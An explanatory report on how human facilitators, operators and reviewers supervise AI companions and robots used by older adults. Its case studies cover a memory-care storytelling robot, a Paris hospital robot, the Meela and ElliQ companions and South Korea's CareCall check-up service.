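Facilitators in a group mostly help the people who ask, and people ask about problems they can see. Sixth Tone's *Teacher, My Bot Has No Girl* describes an AI class for older adults in eastern China, where three instructors went from row to row dealing with muted phones, lost Wi-Fi and small text. The lead instructor also encouraged students with diabetes or high blood pressure to ask the chatbot for meal suggestions. A student who received bad dietary advice in clear, friendly language would have had no reason to ask for help.

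One-to-one observation gives a much better view. *Learning from Elders* (Li, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier pilot at a Seattle retirement community in which two residents thought aloud as they used a prototype of the chatbot. The team could report that both found the dining menu and added an event to a calendar.

For the workshop, Chen and colleagues reduced the need for close supervision by limiting the chatbot's topics. It drew on the community's official events calendar and was instructed not to give advice on medication, diagnosis or treatment. A wrong answer about the schedule might send someone to an empty dining room. Its recipes were riskier, because they could not have come from the calendar and many people in the community have chronic conditions. Some residents also said they would not use the chatbot for medical or financial matters.

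## Robots with a human beside them in a memory-care home and a geriatric hospital

The retirement-community residents who tried the chatbot lived independently, and most could ask for help when they got stuck. People with dementia may not realise that they are stuck, so someone has to watch each of them more closely. Two studies published in December 2025 placed a human beside the user and a talking robot. In an American memory-care home, an operator chose what the robot said, while in a Paris hospital, a language model composed the replies and a researcher helped when they went wrong.

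### An operator who chose the robot's words

In *Let's make up a story*, Hsu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) adapted an activity called TimeSlips for a robot. A TimeSlips facilitator shows people with dementia a picture, asks open questions about it and builds their answers into a story. Participants don't need to remember anything correctly, because invented answers work just as well.

The researchers watched two experienced facilitators lead four sessions, then turned the facilitators' questions into lines for QTrobot, a humanoid about 25 inches tall with a screen for a face. The robot could ask what the people in a picture were doing, say "Tell me more about it" or clap its hands. Sixteen people aged 71 to 91 took part in 19 sessions, most of which lasted 15 to 30 minutes. The home's director told the researchers to expect participants with mild to moderate dementia. The team excluded people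 with severe dementia and did not record each participant's stage.

The robot could not hold a conversation by itself, so a person operated it, a method known as Wizard-of-Oz. Researchers usually hide the operator to see how people would respond to a machine nobody has built yet.

Hsu and colleagues used two control screens. The first let the operator choose any line at any point and type new ones. The second removed the typing and limited the choices, because the team wanted a procedure that software could later take over. If someone asked a question that no stored line could answer, the operator repeated the robot's last question or moved on to the next. With the second screen, the researchers had therefore read every possible sentence in advance, as with the older scripted devices, but a human still chose which one to use.

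### Why the operator stayed in view

Hsu and colleagues did not let an LLM generate the robot's words freely because they feared it might produce untrustworthy language or "lack moral intent".

The team had ethical and practical reasons for seating the operator beside the robot and the participant. Staff in the home already helped people with technology, so having a visible helper was similar to ordinary life there. The operator could also help immediately, which the team thought made participants feel more secure.

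Some deception remained even though the operator sat in view. The researchers told participants that the operator belonged to the research team, but nobody's feedback mentioned that a person was controlling the robot, and one participant was delighted by its "spontaneous remarks". Someone with dementia may see the operator and hear the explanation but still lose track of who is choosing the robot's words, so one explanation at the start may not be enough.

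The researchers asked people whether they were excited to take part and treated an enthusiastic answer as consent. They did not ask people to repeat the study's purpose in their own words because that might have felt like an interrogation. They acknowledged that they could not fully gauge what people had understood. Participants could leave at any time.

### What the operator did, and how the sessions went

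The sessions took place in an open room where other people came and went, and participants sometimes could not hear the robot. When that happened, the operator repeated or rephrased its question. If someone seemed confused or overwhelmed, the operator could move the robot on to another question. One woman kept saying "I don't know" and looked uncomfortable, so the operator had the robot compliment her answers, and she carried on. At the end the operator read the story back, because the robot could not summarise it.

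An operator could also watch for distress that checking the robot's wording would not predict. A woman looking at a picture of a boy with a paper boat beside a lake said that a child near water needs an adult, and the robot asked whether she had any memories of that. She described how a pony had carried her into deep water when she was four and could not swim, and how a stranger had rescued her. She told the story willingly, but the same question could have reminded someone else of a drowning.

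Sessions averaged 16 minutes. All 16 participants shared personal memories and invented details for the stories, and in 15 of the 19 sessions they responded directly to the robot's prompts. Nine gave positive feedback about the activity, while two seemed indifferent. Ten participants blamed their difficulties on their own limitations. One said, "My head's a little foggy today." A facilitator can tell someone who does this that the question was unclear or that the robot was hard to hear.

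Hsu and colleagues did not log how often participants struggled or how often the operator stepped in, so we cannot tell how much the sessions depended on the operator's help. They also had no comparison group in which the operator asked the questions without the robot. They observed that people behaved more casually with the robot than in the sessions led by expert facilitators. This may be a real advantage, but they watched only a handful of sessions.

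The arrangement saved no labour. Nineteen sessions of 16 minutes took about five hours of one person's undivided attention, not counting preparation. The same operator ran every session and had watched the experts beforehand, so a busy care worker might not do as well. Participants also lost some freedom to steer the conversation, because the robot's stored lines could not answer many of the questions they might ask. They asked it 119 questions, including some about itself.

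### A hospital robot that composed its own replies

In *Integrating a Large Language Model Into a Socially Assistive Robot*, Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues (2025) let outpatients aged 60 or over freely question ARI, a wheeled humanoid robot 1.65 metres tall, at Broca Hospital in Paris. The participants had come to the geriatric day hospital for a consultation. They could ask ARI for directions, information about appointments or entertainment.

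From May to July 2023, ARI used a conventional dialogue system built largely on rules and stored answers. From September to December, it used Vicuna-13B, an LLM released that year, on servers reserved for the project. *Socially Pertinent Robots in Gerontological Healthcare* (Alameda-Pineda, Addlesee and colleagues, 2024) reports that an early version responded to every remark, so it interrupted patients who were talking to their companions. The team then collected examples of group conversation in Wizard-of-Oz sessions and used them to design and test the later system.

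Blavette and colleagues recruited 41 patients but analysed only 28, of whom 10 met the first version and 18 the second. The others had refused to engage with the robot, run into a technical malfunction or withdrawn their consent to filming. These exclusions probably make the robot look better than it was, since they removed some of the people who liked it least and some of the sessions where it broke down. Alameda-Pineda and colleagues report that the robot's size put some people off when they first saw it.

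The 28 patients averaged 26.3 out of 30 on a standard test of cognition, on which a score of 26 or more is generally considered normal. As a group, they were therefore much less impaired than the people in the memory-care home, although the lowest score was 18.

### Errors before and after the LLM

The researchers divided the video recordings into 130 exchanges, each running from something the patient said to the robot's reply or failure to reply. They looked for four kinds of error:

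- A **comprehension failure** was silence or a stock reply such as "I don't understand."
- An **inappropriate reply** was irrelevant, incoherent or socially out of place. For example, a patient asked the time of an appointment and the robot gave the hospital's opening hours.
- An **incomplete utterance** broke off too soon, such as directions to the toilets that stopped halfway.
- A **technical error** was a malfunction such as lost sound or a frozen screen.

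An exchange counted as successful if the robot gave a relevant, coherent reply that dealt with the request. One exchange could contain several kinds of error.

| | First version (36 exchanges) | LLM version (94 exchanges) |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 10 (27.8%) | 66 (70.2%) |
| Successful | 9 (25%) | 70 (74.5%) |
| Comprehension failure | 17 (47.2%) | 16 (17%) |
| Inappropriate reply | 13 (36.1%) | 14 (14.9%) |
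| Incomplete utterance | 0 | 14 (14.9%) |
| Technical error | 4 (11.1%) | 11 (11.7%) |

The LLM version was much better, but 28 of its 94 exchanges, or about 30%, still contained an error. Only 66 exchanges were free of errors but 70 succeeded, so at least four succeeded despite an error. The other 24 failed. The LLM version also stopped partway through some replies, which the old version never did.

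Each patient in the second group had about five exchanges. If errors occurred at random, the chance of five exchanges without one would be 0.702⁵, or about 17%, so roughly five patients in six would meet at least one error. The true share was probably lower, because errors probably clustered among patients whose speech was hard for the robot to process. Facilitators should still expect to deal with errors in most sessions.

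The LLM may not account for all of the improvement. Different people took part in each wave, and they may have asked different kinds of questions. The team also adapted the speech recogniser between the waves. Better cognition does not explain the result, because the second group had slightly lower cognitive scores than the first. The statistical tests treated exchanges as independent although each patient contributed several, so the improvement is less certain than the p-value below 0.001 implies. The same problem affected the incident rate in the fraud role-plays.

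Vicuna-13B is also very old for a language model, and current models would probably give fewer irrelevant answers. A better model would not fix every fault, though. Blavette and colleagues report that the speech recogniser confused some words and that the robot could not listen while it was speaking. Chan and colleagues reviewed 40 studies of conversational AI for people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment and their caregivers, and concluded that speech recognition was still the main technical constraint. The 30% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a robot built today would fail, but these speech problems are a reason not to assume that the rate is now close to zero.

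The four categories also did not clearly cover replies that were fluent but false. In an example from Alameda-Pineda and colleagues, someone tells ARI, "We are hungry," and the robot gives directions to the café but adds an invented instruction to fast before the visit. The reply is relevant, coherent and complete, so it might have counted as a success. A facilitator who did not know the patient's appointments could also have missed the mistake, and a patient with diabetes might have gone without lunch.

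### Who was in the room in Paris

A researcher stayed throughout each session to help if necessary, but interfered as little as possible. Alameda-Pineda and colleagues describe a team of two for the wider project. The facilitator ran the session and helped the participant, while the other researcher filled in an observation sheet and used a tablet to check the robot, mark its errors and stop it if necessary. The project's engineers designed the tablet's controls for medical researchers and hospital staff because no engineer would be there.

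Both researchers could see and hear the whole exchange, but neither approved the LLM's replies before the robot spoke them. Most of the help came after the patient became confused. Patients asked the researcher whether they had to talk to the robot, what they could ask it and whether they had to start over. Several blamed themselves for the robot's failures and wondered whether they had spoken loudly enough or whether a face mask was the problem.

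The robot's screen showed the words it had recognised, so patients could check them against what they had said. One patient pointed out that the robot had transcribed a question correctly but had not answered it. Such a transcript takes no staff time, but it helps only people who can read the screen and remember what they said.

When interviewers asked about the robot's mistakes, participants were moderately concerned but found the human supervision reassuring. Patients scored the robot's acceptability at 12.8 out of 30 in the first wave and 20.8 in the second, both below the 25.81 threshold for high acceptability. They had met the robot with a helper nearby, and might have scored it lower if they had met it alone.

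A session took about 45 minutes, including the consent form and questionnaires, but the recorded exchanges lasted only about four minutes per patient. Each attending researcher spent about 21 hours on the 28 sessions. A hospital would not need the questionnaires but would still need someone to introduce the robot and deal with breakdowns.

### The case for a facilitated introduction

Blavette and colleagues recommend that a facilitator help older adults get to know a robot before they use it alone. The facilitator would demonstrate how to phrase questions, explain what the robot can and cannot do and help when a conversation breaks down. Users could experiment without pressure to perform well. The researchers expect this to speed up learning, reduce frustration and build confidence, and consider it especially important for beginners and people with cognitive impairment.

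The patients' questions support the idea, since many were about basic rules that a short demonstration could have explained. *Acceptability and Usability of a Socially Assistive Robot* (Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper by the same team, quotes a patient who said of using the robot, "When you're used to it, it's easy, but not the first time."

Neither paper tested the recommendation. Every patient met the robot once, with a researcher present, and nobody returned to use it alone. Some patients kept treating the robot as a human conversation partner after repeated errors, and Blavette and colleagues cite earlier research in which such expectations persisted after repeated exposure. A person with dementia may also forget the introduction by the next visit. The facilitator would then have to repeat it every time, and the patient might never be able to use the robot alone.

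Familiarisation also does more to help people take part than to protect them. A patient who has learned to speak clearly and wait for the robot to finish is no better able to recognise an invented instruction to fast. The facilitator would have to teach this skill separately, perhaps by showing the patient a wrong answer and explaining whom to ask.

The companion paper covers 97 patients and relatives over three waves, with different people in each. Average usability rose from 47.9 to 57.4 to 69.3 out of 100, just below the paper's threshold of 72 for a marketable product. Participants in the third wave also reported needing less help than those in the first. However, the third version of the robot added a feature listed as "operator speech control", so some of the later improvement may have come from the human operator. The researchers accept that hospitals will not always have someone available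 to help, and suggest that the robot itself should also be able to explain what it does and which questions it can answer.

### What dementia professionals expect of a facilitator

Most of the help in Paris was practical. Conversations about a person's past require other skills, which professionals who used SENSE-GARDEN, an earlier technology for reminiscence, have described. SENSE-GARDEN is a room where someone with dementia can look at family photographs and films, listen to familiar music, smell scents linked to their life or ride a stationary bicycle through footage of their home town. It is not conversational AI. A care professional chooses the material and talks with the resident, usually one-to-one for 30 to 60 minutes.

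*Towards personalized dementia care through meaningful activities supported by technology* (Goodall, Taraldsen and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with eight professionals who had used the SENSE-GARDEN room for about a year with people with moderate to severe dementia. The professionals worked in care homes in Norway, Belgium and Portugal and a hospital in Romania. The lead researcher, who conducted the interviews, belonged to the SENSE-GARDEN project. This may have encouraged favourable answers, although most of the professionals voiced complaints.

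They thought the quality of a session depended heavily on who led it, and that not all staff were suited to the task. They also wanted each resident to keep the same facilitator, who learns which music the resident is tired of and can tell whether a blank expression means boredom or concentration. One professional described a man whose face normally showed nothing but who once laughed at a piece of music. A facilitator who didn't know him might have stopped the music long before he laughed.

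Unhappy memories are bound to come up during reminiscence. The professionals wanted a facilitator who could help a resident through complex feelings and who knew when to stop the session. One suggested a psychologist or someone else who could give that support. This is a higher standard than in the fraud role-plays, where the researcher had to stop if the model wrote something unintended. In reminiscence, even material that is just as planned can sadden a resident, and the facilitator has to decide from the resident's reaction whether the sadness is part of a good conversation or a reason to end it.

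Relatives can make that judgement easier or harder. They know the stories behind the photographs. Some told staff that they had not seen the resident so much like their old self in a long time, but some were upset when the resident did not recognise a picture. A relative who is hoping for a particular memory may press for it, and the facilitator then has to look after both the relative and the resident.

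One resident came to harm only after a session, when she was back on the ward. She had been talking about her mother with the facilitator and asked the nurses about her. The nurses did not know about the conversation and told her that her mother was dead. She became furious and slept badly. Some of the staff suggested that she stop going, but she continued and, according to the professional who told the story, liked it a lot. A short handover could have prepared the nurses. Withdrawing the activity would have protected her from another such evening, but it would also have taken away something she enjoyed.

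Residents in the care homes visited two or three times a week, which works out to one to three hours of a professional's time per resident, not counting preparation. Families answered a 75-item questionnaire and supplied photographs. The software was supposed to use earlier reactions to assemble new sessions automatically, but this never worked as planned, and some staff went back to making slides in PowerPoint.

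An LLM could take over some of this work, but it would also ask questions that the facilitator had not chosen. Zhao and colleagues reduce that risk by giving the model a profile that includes the person's emotional triggers. Mazuz and Yamazaki propose that the robot show the picture and fill the pauses while the caregiver watches the person's eyes and posture and changes course if the person becomes agitated. The caregiver would still need to be in the room, but would be free to pay attention to the person.

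### Control before the robot speaks, or help afterwards

The operator in the memory-care home was a gate, in Baum and Laux's terms, because the robot stayed silent until a human picked a line. The operator could still choose a bad question, but participants never heard an invented fact that no human had seen. This required one trained person per participant, and the robot could not answer much of what people might ask it. In Paris, the robot could try to answer anything, and the researcher was a switch who could stop it or repair the damage. About three in ten exchanges contained an error, and the patient usually encountered it before anyone could help.

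Most exchanges in Paris went well without help, but the researcher had to attend them all because nobody could predict which ones would fail. The arrangement would need less staff time only if the hospital let people use the robot alone and accepted that some errors would go uncorrected until the user found a member of staff.

As a compromise, Hsu and colleagues suggest that a future version of their robot ask prewritten questions and use an LLM to respond to people's answers, with a care partner nearby. The robot could then handle unexpected questions, but the LLM would also compose the most delicate replies. Responding well to a woman who has just described nearly drowning in a lake is much harder than approving the scripted question about the lake beforehand, and the care partner would hear the response at the same time she did.

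The harm a robot can do before a facilitator steps in depends on the conversation. If ARI sends a patient down the wrong corridor, a researcher can call the patient back. But if a reminiscence robot asks a grieving resident when her mother is coming to visit, the facilitator can comfort her and end the session only after she has heard the question.

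## An AI phone companion in senior living, and the staff who support it

Each session with the robots in the memory-care home and the Paris hospital took at least one person's full attention. RiverSpring Living, which runs a campus for older adults in the Bronx, New York, tried an arrangement that needs far less staff time. An AI called Meela phones residents, who talk to it without a facilitator. Afterwards, software passes selected remarks to staff.

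### How RiverSpring chose the residents

David Finkelstein, RiverSpring's chief information officer, and Josh Sach, Meela's founder, recount the pilot in *Meela and RiverSpring*, an episode of the podcast Raising Tech. Around 2021, the family of a man who had died in RiverSpring's nursing home gave the organisation a large donation to spend only on technology. RiverSpring set up a team to test products in small pilots. RiverSpring wanted to be the first to try Meela, and Sach's start-up agreed to stop pursuing other customers in the meantime.

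Care managers, social workers and activities staff helped present Meela at meetings of residents and families. The campus has roughly 600 residents. Staff excluded people who could not manage a telephone conversation, and did not tell some of them about Meela. About 50 of the remaining residents wanted to take part.

*Leveraging an AI-Driven Voice Companion to Enhance Mental Health in Older Adults* (2025) reports a smaller formal assessment, in which the team approached 33 residents, enrolled 28 and assessed 23 both before and after a four-week period. Most of the 28 lived in nursing homes or in assisted living, where residents get help with daily tasks. The 23 made up about 4% of the campus. The screening had excluded many of the people a facilitator would most need to protect.

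Finkelstein still thinks Meela can help people with dementia. He says that answering a ringing phone is one of the last reflexes people lose, and that a call can help even if the resident says only two or three words. Such a resident might not understand who is calling. Sach says anyone can end the calls by telling Meela to stop, but a person who picks up the phone by reflex may be unable to, in which case someone else would have to notice that the calls were unwelcome.

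RiverSpring also tried to enrol its home-care patients and mostly failed. The patient, their caregiver and a member of Meela's team had to meet in person so that someone could explain the product and help with the first call or two. Meela has since developed an enrolment process that a caregiver or relative can carry out alone. This removes the scheduling problem, but the person who introduces the AI may now know little more about it than the patient does.

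### What happens in a call, and what staff see

Meela works on any telephone, including a landline, so residents don't have to learn a new device. It calls at set times, and residents can also call it. Each call begins with a statement that Meela is an AI companion, which is harder to miss than the notice that scrolled off Thongbue Wongbandue's screen. Meela refers to earlier conversations and is supposed to avoid medical, legal, financial and sexual topics.

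Marvin Marcus, 83, talks to Meela about sports and music roughly three times a week. "If I talk about sports details with people, the eyes glaze over," he says in CBS News' *AI companion helps Bronx senior living facility residents combat loneliness*. At first he insisted on calling Meela "it", but he now says "she". Calls average ten minutes, and some last more than an hour, according to a press report quoted in the blog post *AI: Filling a Need for Seniors* (2025).

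RiverSpring's medical director, Zachary Palace, receives bullet points from the conversations so he can watch for physical or emotional problems. If a resident complains of a sore knee for several days, Meela can send him an alert. Remarks about cold food can go to the food service director, and remarks about an overheated room to the engineers. *Meela Delivers Companionship and AI-Powered Conversation to America's Seniors*, a page by Meela investor Bain Capital Ventures, also describes real-time alerts about problems such as chest pain, which appear on a dashboard for staff to follow up.

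This approach combines after-session review with escalation, and it saves a lot of time. Nearly 70 residents were taking part when CBS News visited. If each talked for ten minutes three times a week, listening to every call would take about 35 hours a week, while spending one minute on a summary of each call would take about three and a half hours.

The saving depends on software picking out the right remarks. Every alert that Finkelstein, Sach and the investor describe concerns something the resident says, such as a pain or a complaint, rather than a bad reply from Meela. In News 12 Long Island's *AI companion helps older adults combat loneliness*, Marcus said that Meela had once helped him deal with a difficult fellow resident by suggesting that he give mostly yes or no answers. That was harmless, but it was personal advice outside the forbidden topics. If Meela advised someone to placate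 a neighbour who was bullying them, the bullet points might mention the quarrel and leave out the advice.

Alerts also reach staff in real time only if someone is watching the dashboard, and residents can call Meela at any hour. Neither RiverSpring nor Meela says in these accounts how many alerts staff received, how quickly they responded, or how many worrying remarks produced no alert. Without this information, nobody can compare the system with a human listener.

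### Measured results

The study used two standard questionnaires, the PHQ-9 for depression (scored from 0 to 27) and the GAD-7 for anxiety (0 to 21). LeadingAge, an American association of aging-services providers, reports that PHQ-9 scores fell by an average of 5.7 points among residents with more serious depressive symptoms. It also reports that anxiety scores fell across the whole group, and that people who started with worse symptoms improved more.

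A drop of 5.7 points is large enough to matter to a patient. But the study had no control group, and people who score high once tend to score lower the next time even if nothing has helped them (regression to the mean). If the whole group averages M and a subgroup starts at B, the subgroup's expected second score is M + r × (B − M), where r is the correlation between the two measurements.

Suppose, for illustration, that the whole group averaged 8, the more depressed residents averaged 15, and the correlation between first and second scores was 0.7. The more depressed residents' expected second score would be 8 + 0.7 × 7 = 12.9, a fall of 2.1 points without treatment. With a correlation of 0.5, the fall would be 3.5 points. Regression to the mean could therefore account for much of the improvement, though probably not all of it.

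Other things may have contributed. Some people in nursing homes are recovering from an illness and would have felt better a month later anyway. Residents also received extra attention from staff during the pilot. Five of the 28 who enrolled did not complete both assessments. Finkelstein says some residents tried Meela for a couple of weeks and did not enjoy it. If the five were among them, the final scores leave out people who did not enjoy the calls.

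Sach cites "95 and 99% confidence" in the reductions, which means that chance alone would rarely produce changes so large, not that Meela caused them. Finkelstein calls the work "a true clinical trial," but its authors described it as a preliminary feasibility study and asked for larger, controlled studies. Finkelstein also says loneliness improved, while Palace and LeadingAge mention improvements only in depression and anxiety.

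RiverSpring also had an interest in the outcome. It had negotiated the exclusive pilot, its medical director and ethics board oversaw the assessment, and Finkelstein sees helping Meela's team "get the word out" as part of his job. The donation covered the initial cost of RiverSpring's technology projects. LeadingAge is not fully independent either, because RiverSpring is a patron of its technology centre. Meela was free to use when CBS News reported on it, but the company planned to charge a monthly subscription. These interests don't make the scores wrong, but an independent team should repeat the study before other facilities rely on it.

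### What staff noticed and what the company claims

Palace told News 12 Long Island that residents who used Meela were going to bingo, music and concerts more often. The claim is plausible because RiverSpring can upload its activities calendar, and Meela can then mention, for example, that bingo starts at two. But it is a staff impression, and Palace gave no attendance figures.

In one of Finkelstein's own stories, a woman left a group of residents who had gathered to watch the Super Bowl because her phone rang for her appointed call with Meela. Finkelstein tells this as a sign of how much residents value the calls, but the woman also gave up human company to talk to a machine.

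In Fortune (2023), Julianne Holt-Lunstad, a psychologist who studies social isolation, compares loneliness to hunger, an unpleasant feeling that pushes people to seek what they lack. She suggests that AI company might dull the feeling without meeting the need. Meela could lead some residents to go to bingo and others to stay in their rooms. RiverSpring could check for these effects by comparing residents' attendance at activities before and after they enrolled.

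The remaining figures come from the company's side. Bain Capital Ventures says that in early pilots more than half of participants were still talking to Meela after 90 days, that they rated it 4 out of 5 on average, and that 35% had at least one call longer than 25 minutes. The page does not give the number of participants. The retention figure implies that a large minority had stopped within three months. The length of a call alone does not show whether it reflects a good conversation or growing dependence.

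### ElliQ in New York homes

New York State's Office for the Aging has placed a different AI companion, ElliQ, with older adults who often have nobody nearby, whereas a nurse at RiverSpring can walk down the corridor to check on a resident. ElliQ is a small tabletop robot with a tablet, and it starts conversations on its own. Fry (2023), in *She was overwhelmed with loneliness after losing her husband of 65 years*, describes a widow whom ElliQ greets in the kitchen with "Good morning, peanut!" UC Davis profiles another user, Judy Washington, a 74-year-old who lives alone and has limited mobility after a stroke. ElliQ reminds her to exercise and take her medication, and keeps track of when she comes and goes.

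Local agencies distribute the devices, and their leaders agree that ElliQ is no substitute for human contact. The office's director, Greg Olsen, told Fortune that he wished he could "make a person show up" for every older adult without family or friends. A case manager who already arranges a client's services could judge whether ElliQ suits them and ask about it on later visits. But these visits are occasional, and the case manager does not hear the conversations between them. Fortune (2025) reports that participants used ElliQ for an average of 28 minutes a day, five days a week, or about two hours and 20 minutes a week.

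The same article reports that the vast majority of users said their loneliness had declined. This is weaker evidence than RiverSpring's. Unless someone measured loneliness before the device arrived, users had to judge the change from memory. They may also have wanted to please the agency that gave them the robot. People who disliked ElliQ and sent it back would be easy to miss.

Nancy Berlinger, a bioethicist, worries in the article that caregivers may pull back because a chatbot is present. Portacolone and Feddoes (2023), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Play a Role in Cultivating Social Connections*, draw on case studies of older Americans living alone and warn that AI can reduce physical contact. If an agency cut back visits to a client who seemed happy with ElliQ, it would lose its best chance to notice that something had gone wrong.

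### The technical support that care workers already provide

Plans for AI in care homes often assume that staff will be around to help. For *Providing Tech Support as Care Work Among Care Workers*, Wu, Ross and Kim (2026) interviewed 20 such workers, all paid staff at assisted living facilities in the Greater New York area. They included caregivers, nurses, case managers and an administrator, with an average of 4.9 years' experience. The interviews covered technology in general, mostly phones, tablets and video calls, rather than conversational AI.

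Few workers mentioned technology when they first listed their duties, but it turned out to be a regular part of their day when the interviewers asked about it directly. Workers connected video calls, explained app updates and set up virtual-reality headsets. They rang families to arrange calls and ask permission. They coaxed reluctant residents into trying devices and calmed those who panicked when something stopped working.

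Some staff also supervised residents' use of technology. One facility did not let residents use its equipment alone, partly because staff feared they would "mess things up". At another, an administrator stood by while a resident used an electronic pill dispenser, because the resident had already missed a dose. A nurse whose facility had a voice assistant said it often misheard Spanish-speaking residents, who then turned to staff for help. Meela works in 14 languages, which might spare staff some of that work if it recognises older speakers' accents.

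Wu and colleagues did not measure how long any of this took. A medication assistant estimated that residents asked for instructions on using their phones "80% of time" and described five people calling out at once. A nurse said that virtual-reality sessions could take hours. Residents seldom remembered explanations, so workers kept repeating them.

The workers disagreed about whether supporting the AI companion was part of their job. Some saw it as a natural part of care and enjoyed residents' gratitude. Others wanted the facility to hire a specialist, assign particular staff or teach residents to manage alone. The paper does not report what training the workers had received, but it recommends paid workshops. It also finds that the work is largely missing from job descriptions and that employers seldom recognise it. The workers earn their normal wages while doing it, but the facility has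 not set aside time for it, so they have less time for other tasks.

Twenty volunteers from one region cannot show how common these problems are. Managers had to approve the study and referred potential participants, which may have discouraged complaints. The participants were also younger than the typical American care worker and reported no trouble with technology themselves, so older colleagues might find the same work harder.

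The interviews still cast doubt on any safety plan that relies only on staff being present. A worker with five residents calling cannot follow a ten-minute conversation closely enough to catch a false statement. Even five minutes of support a week for each of 70 residents adds up to almost six hours, which the facility would have to take from something else or pay for. It would also need to decide who covers for the facilitator when another resident needs the toilet.

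Meela works over the telephone, so it needs much less technical support, but its alerts create other work for staff. When an alert mentions a sore knee, somebody is expected to visit the resident. South Korean cities have municipal workers who review AI check-up calls, whereas RiverSpring's alerts go to a medical director, a food service director and engineers, who already have other jobs. If many alerts are trivial, busy staff will probably start to skim them.

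### What residents do not want others to hear

Staff need to know something about a conversation to make it safer, but residents may not want them to know. In *Not in the Café*, LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues explored this with 37 residents, aged 70 to 94, of an independent living facility in the north-eastern United States. In groups of six to ten, the residents tried two voice companions through a speaker on the table, one for finding events and one for planning meals. They also discussed drawings of situations that might arise after longer use.

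In one drawing, a woman is telling visiting relatives about upcoming events when her AI companion remarks that she has not been to one for over a week. In another, a woman is about to eat cake in front of her son when her companion reminds her that she is pre-diabetic. Participants found these remarks embarrassing or insulting. One called the first "sort of tattling on you" and said that residents had not moved there to report their activities to their families. A filter for harmful content would probably let both remarks through, because they are accurate and kindly meant.

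They objected just as much to disclosures in front of neighbours. One did not want "that contraption" in the café at all. Some remembered smart speakers interrupting conversations, and they suspected a companion would always be listening. But one participant thought a reminder about pre-diabetes was wonderful, as long as it was programmed.

These were reactions to drawings and brief trials, and people spoke in front of the neighbours whose presence was at issue, so anyone with a more private worry had good reason to keep quiet about it. *Navigating Privacy and Trust* (LaRubbio, Grba and Freed, 2025) cites an earlier study in which older adults saw voice assistants as a way to get help with drug use, sex, isolation and dementia, because they might be uncomfortable raising these subjects with clinicians, relatives or friends.

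A facilitator in the room could therefore make a conversation both safer and less useful. A resident worried about her memory may ask an AI whether it is normal to forget a grandchild's name, but talk about the weather if a care worker is sitting beside her. The worker might then conclude that all was well. None of these studies compared what residents say with and without a listener, so the size of the effect is unknown.

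Meela's calls have no facilitator, but they are less private than they seem. Sach gives trouble with a roommate as a typical reason to talk to Meela, and in a shared room that roommate may hear half the conversation, or all of it if the resident needs the loudspeaker. Palace then sees a summary. Residents must consent to recording and transcription, but someone who agreed months ago may forget during a friendly chat that staff will learn about it. Residents also cannot check what Meela has recorded, because the company does not give transcripts to them or their families.

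Finkelstein wants Meela to pick up remarks that fall short of a complaint, and to slip RiverSpring's questions into the conversation in place of a formal survey. This could get a resident warmer food without their having to complain. But residents depend on the staff they might criticise, and someone who tells a phone companion that a night nurse was rough may not want the nurse's employer to know. Yet the remark may be the only evidence of mistreatment. A facility that collects such remarks needs a rule about who sees them, and the rule should exclude the nurse's direct supervisor.

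Reminding residents aloud at the start of each call that staff will receive a summary would be more honest, though it might make them more guarded. Facilities could also let residents choose which subjects to share, with a stated exception for emergencies. LaRubbio, Grba and Freed describe research in which older adults wanted an assistant to work for them alone for as long as possible and to share more with caregivers if their health declined. Someone would have to decide when to start sharing more, preferably with the resident and in advance.

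NCOA recommends regular check-ins about how the person uses the AI, whether they are becoming too attached and whether its information is accurate. A care worker who asks these questions learns only what the resident chooses to share, and will miss anything the resident has forgotten or never recognised as a problem.

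## South Korea's check-up calls, reviewed by municipal workers afterwards

Unlike RiverSpring, local governments in South Korea assign staff to review AI phone calls afterwards. The service is CLOVA CareCall, from the Korean internet company Naver. It phones socially isolated people, most of whom live alone, and chats with them about how they are.

The check-up calls are mainly intended to prevent "lonely deaths", in which someone dies alone and nobody finds the body for a long time. South Korea recorded more than 3,920 of them in 2024, according to Tuoi Tre News' *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026).

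### From the phone call to the municipality

Jo, Epstein and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Deploying Conversational AI*, describe the process that Seoul used:

1. CareCall phones the user once or twice a week and chats for two to three minutes about daily life. An LLM composes its side of the conversation.
2. After the call, software rates five health indicators as positive, negative or unknown: meals, sleep, general health, going out and exercise. It also creates an emergency alert if the user has mentioned a symptom such as chest pain, dizziness or difficulty breathing.
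3. The ratings, alerts and recording appear on a web dashboard, where each worker can see the people in their charge.
4. The worker checks the dashboard and listens to recordings for signs of trouble, such as skipped meals or poor sleep.
5. If something seems wrong, the worker tells the team and phones the user.
6. If that call reveals anything noteworthy, the worker sends a report to the officials who provide social care in the user's municipality.

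Nobody can interrupt the AI during the call, so Naver's developers tried to control its replies in advance. Before each reply, the system gives the LLM 20 example conversations along with the current one. The developers checked that the examples were polite and made no promises the system could not keep, such as offering to phone the user's daughter. They also trained the model to make unwanted phrases less likely.

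### The Seoul pilot

Seoul tried CareCall from June to August 2022 with 301 people in their forties to sixties who lived alone. Of these, 87% received a state benefit for households below half the median income. The city chose this age group because it had the highest number of lonely deaths. The pilot is therefore better evidence about how review works than about how older adults respond to the calls.

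To review the calls, the city hired 14 part-time workers through a social enterprise that employs retired people. Most users already received check-up calls from officials, and CareCall's calls added to these.

Jo and colleagues observed workshops with 14 users and interviewed five users, five reviewers and ten developers. They report 34 participants, but they recruited the five interviewed users at the workshops, so there may have been only 29. The reviewers they interviewed worked 16 hours a week and each followed 20 to 28 users. All had relevant experience, mostly in customer support or social services.

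The study probably gives a favourable picture. The workshops included only people who had missed no more than a week of calls, and two of the four researchers worked for Naver, where the lead researcher was an intern. The team also did not examine any calls, so it could report what reviewers remembered catching but not what they missed.

### How long it takes to listen

Nobody measured how long reviewers spent listening, but the length of the recordings can be calculated. Twenty people who each receive two two-minute calls a week produce 80 minutes of recordings, and 28 people who each receive two three-minute calls produce 168 minutes. Listening to everything would take about 1.3 to 2.8 hours, or 8 to 18% of a 16-hour week.

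One reviewer, who followed 26 people, guessed that if she phoned them herself, the conversations would get sidetracked and could last 30 minutes. For a lonely person, these digressions may be the most valuable part of a call. Two 30-minute calls a week to each person would take 26 hours, ten more than she worked each week. The average call might be shorter, but even at 18 minutes, the calls would have filled her working week.

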